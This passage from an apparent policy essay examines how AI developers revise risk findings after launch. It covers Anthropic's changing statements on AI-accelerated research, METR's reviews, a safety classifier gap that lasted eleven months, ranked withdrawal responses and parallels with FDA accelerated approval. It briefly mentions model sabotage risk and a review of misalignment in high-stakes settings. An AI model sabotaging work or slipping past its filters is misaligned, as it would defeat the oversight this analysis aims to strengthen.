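METR's wider assessment used data up to late October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa notes that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. AP (2026) summarized the finding with only the central figure, "around twice as quickly".

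Anthropic's public position changed quickly around the time METR published.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|
| 14 August | AI has sped up its progress by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | It may not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This has already happened in the past, and it may soon meet the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
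| 10 November | The company has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. METR published its findings on 5 November, but Anthropic did not present its decision as a correction of the August figure, so METR's review may not have caused the decision.

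Anthropic made the announcement in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its planned share sale. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it was still working out what meeting the threshold implied.

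The policy does not make clear whether Anthropic must now get an outside review. It requires one for any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past this threshold. Anthropic has said that the company has met the threshold but that its newest released model has not, so it could argue that the requirement does not yet apply.

Anthropic had also reworded the threshold in April and July. Under the July wording, a company whose progress is steady or slowing has not crossed the threshold, even if its progress would be far slower without AI. Because a new definition can reverse a conclusion without any new evidence, a developer that rewords a threshold should also report what it would have concluded under the old wording.

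### Failed safeguards and lifted precautions

Anthropic also revealed in its August report that a safeguard had failed after launch. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a gap in the company's classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

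Better capability tests would not have found this gap. A developer can look for such failures by sending known dangerous requests through each of its products every day and checking that the filters still block them. This would quickly reveal a filter that had stopped working, but not one that missed only unusual requests.

No company appears to have publicly removed a safeguard because a thorough test found a model less dangerous than feared. Anthropic raised the possibility of doing so for Claude Opus 4 but kept the safeguards.

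The nearest example is a rule change in 2024, when Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous ability into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test more and prepare safeguards faster, but would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards. The company had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not justify them. The change loosened a trigger for future models and removed no existing protection.

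The shortage of examples may mean that the precautions were justified. It may also mean that nobody paid for the tests that would show otherwise, since the users blocked by an unnecessary filter gain the most from its removal but can't run those tests.

### A procedure for revising results

Before launch, a developer should write down which findings would change its decision. Anthropic has done part of this. Its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which METR (2025) reviewed, defined which future models its conclusion would cover. Its Opus 4.6 report listed claims that had to remain true for the conclusion to carry over. METR wanted Anthropic to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because a rival with weaker safeguards might give the model more chances for sabotage. If that claim were on the list, a large contract with a rival would prompt a new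 assessment.

Each report needs a date, a version number and the exact checkpoint tested. The checkpoint matters because a developer can change a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol in August. When the developer corrects a figure, it should leave the old one visible and explain the change, as METR did with its time horizons.

The developer should also list the people it will tell. Those who approved the launch need to know first, because they can restrict the model. Outside evaluators, government institutes and customers may have relied on the old result, so they should hear soon afterwards. If the details would help attackers, the developer can announce that it has corrected the result but withhold them until it has fixed the problem.

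The last step is to rank the possible responses. In the earlier invented example, experts considered a model dangerous if it could score 80 on a cyber test. Suppose a developer has released a hosted model with ordinary filters, believing the model could score at most 62. The developer might commit to the following steps.

| Upper end of the revised range | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Publish the correction |
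| 70–74 | Tighten the filters and monitor use more closely |
| 75–79 | Pass hacking requests to a weaker model, except for vetted users |
| 80 or more | Withdraw the model until adequate safeguards are ready |

Because the table uses the upper end of the range, an uncertain result counts against the model until somebody narrows the range. Each response also needs a deadline and a named person who can order it. The later steps work only for a hosted model, since a developer can't recall published weights.

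### What company policies include

Anthropic's current policy contains much of this procedure, but it has gaps.

| Step | What the policy provides |
|---|---|
| State what would change the decision | It defines thresholds but does not specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed one |
| Date and version each report | Each report applies to a date no more than 30 days before publication, and the policy has a change log |
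| Name who must be told | The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and at least 200 employees receive the full report; outside reviewers do in some cases |
| Rank the responses | It contains no ranked list |

The policy also requires each of Anthropic's risk reports to cover noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last one. The report must discuss whether decisions to use new models internally between reports still look reasonable given later information.

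Anthropic can take longer to publish new evidence about a model it has already released. It must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. But it has no such deadline for announcing that it underestimated a model already on sale or that a safeguard has changed. It could leave either announcement until its next regular report, up to six months later.

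An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, ranked some responses. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk promptly. It could block some answers or switch to a weaker model, and it would withdraw the model if such measures were not enough. In the current version, Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed either when it has a clear lead with a model past the automated-research threshold or when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its risks are contained. Otherwise, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing to improve safety.

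OpenAI's framework specifies who reviews results and who decides, but without published indicative thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether a corrected score has crossed one. System cards are also an unreliable place for corrections because they describe a model at launch and readers may not reopen them. OpenAI clarified its o1 card only after readers noticed the odd scores. The EU Code goes further by requiring updates on the most capable models every six months.

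### The comparison with accelerated drug approval

Medicine has a longer record of letting companies sell products on early evidence. In 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company can sell such a drug once trials show an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run further trials to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. If these trials fail, the FDA can withdraw its approval.

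Many confirming trials run late. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. About half had become full approvals and about 13% had been withdrawn. Companies had not completed the confirming trials for the other 104, and about a third of those approvals had at least one trial past its planned finishing date.

Withdrawal can be slow even after a trial fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial published in 2019 found no benefit, and the FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020. The manufacturer contested this, and the drug kept its approval until 2023. A December 2022 law lets the FDA require companies to start the confirming trial before approval and gives it a faster way to withdraw drugs.

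AI developers could adopt a similar rule by starting the slow trial before launch and publishing the date it is due to finish. They could also agree to narrow access automatically if the trial runs late. Otherwise the developer benefits from a delay because it can keep selling the model.

Late trials are less useful for AI than for drugs. A drug stays the same for decades, so a trial that finishes four years late still applies to the drug patients are taking, whereas few people will still be using an AI model after four years.

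The comparison with drug approval fails in another way, which makes slow withdrawal more dangerous for AI models. When a confirming trial fails, it usually shows that a drug doesn't help, and the harm falls mainly on patients who chose to take it. A late capability test may show that a model can help someone attack people who never used it. The FDA also has legal power over every drug sold in the United States, but no American regulator can yet make an AI developer finish a trial or withdraw a model because of its result.

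### Would penalties discourage honest reports?

If every correction brings a fine or bad publicity, developers may publish less or wait until they are certain. A company that hides an eleven-month gap in its filters looks safer than one that reports it, unless readers give credit for the disclosure. Some readers do, including Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he was grateful that Anthropic had revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose, and said he had expected mistakes at least as bad.

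If corrections carried no penalty, a developer could release a model on the basis of an optimistic test result, earn money from it and correct the result later. A better rule would penalise delay and concealment but not prompt corrections. For example, a company could report a faulty test within a week of finding the fault without penalty, but would be penalised if it had known about the fault for three months.

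Regulators could also track whether a company's corrections tend to make its models look more or less dangerous. If honest errors are equally likely either way, eight corrections in a row would all make the models look more dangerous only 1 time in 256. Shorter runs are much weaker evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives three successive estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up: at least 1.5 times, about 1.7 and about 1.9. Two increases in a row would happen by chance a quarter of the time, and the true pace was probably rising as well. Outsiders had also guessed low, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

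Outside reviewers also face pressure. Anthropic had the right to veto both of METR's spring reviews. It could also veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined a section where the company had raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low". Anthropic blocked none of the three, and the only redaction was one minor point reworded in March. Still, reviewers who know that a company can stop publication may soften their criticism in advance. METR wants to limit companies to redacting sensitive information. The terms it disclosed for its November review mention only that right, and METR was able to publish the figure of 1.97.
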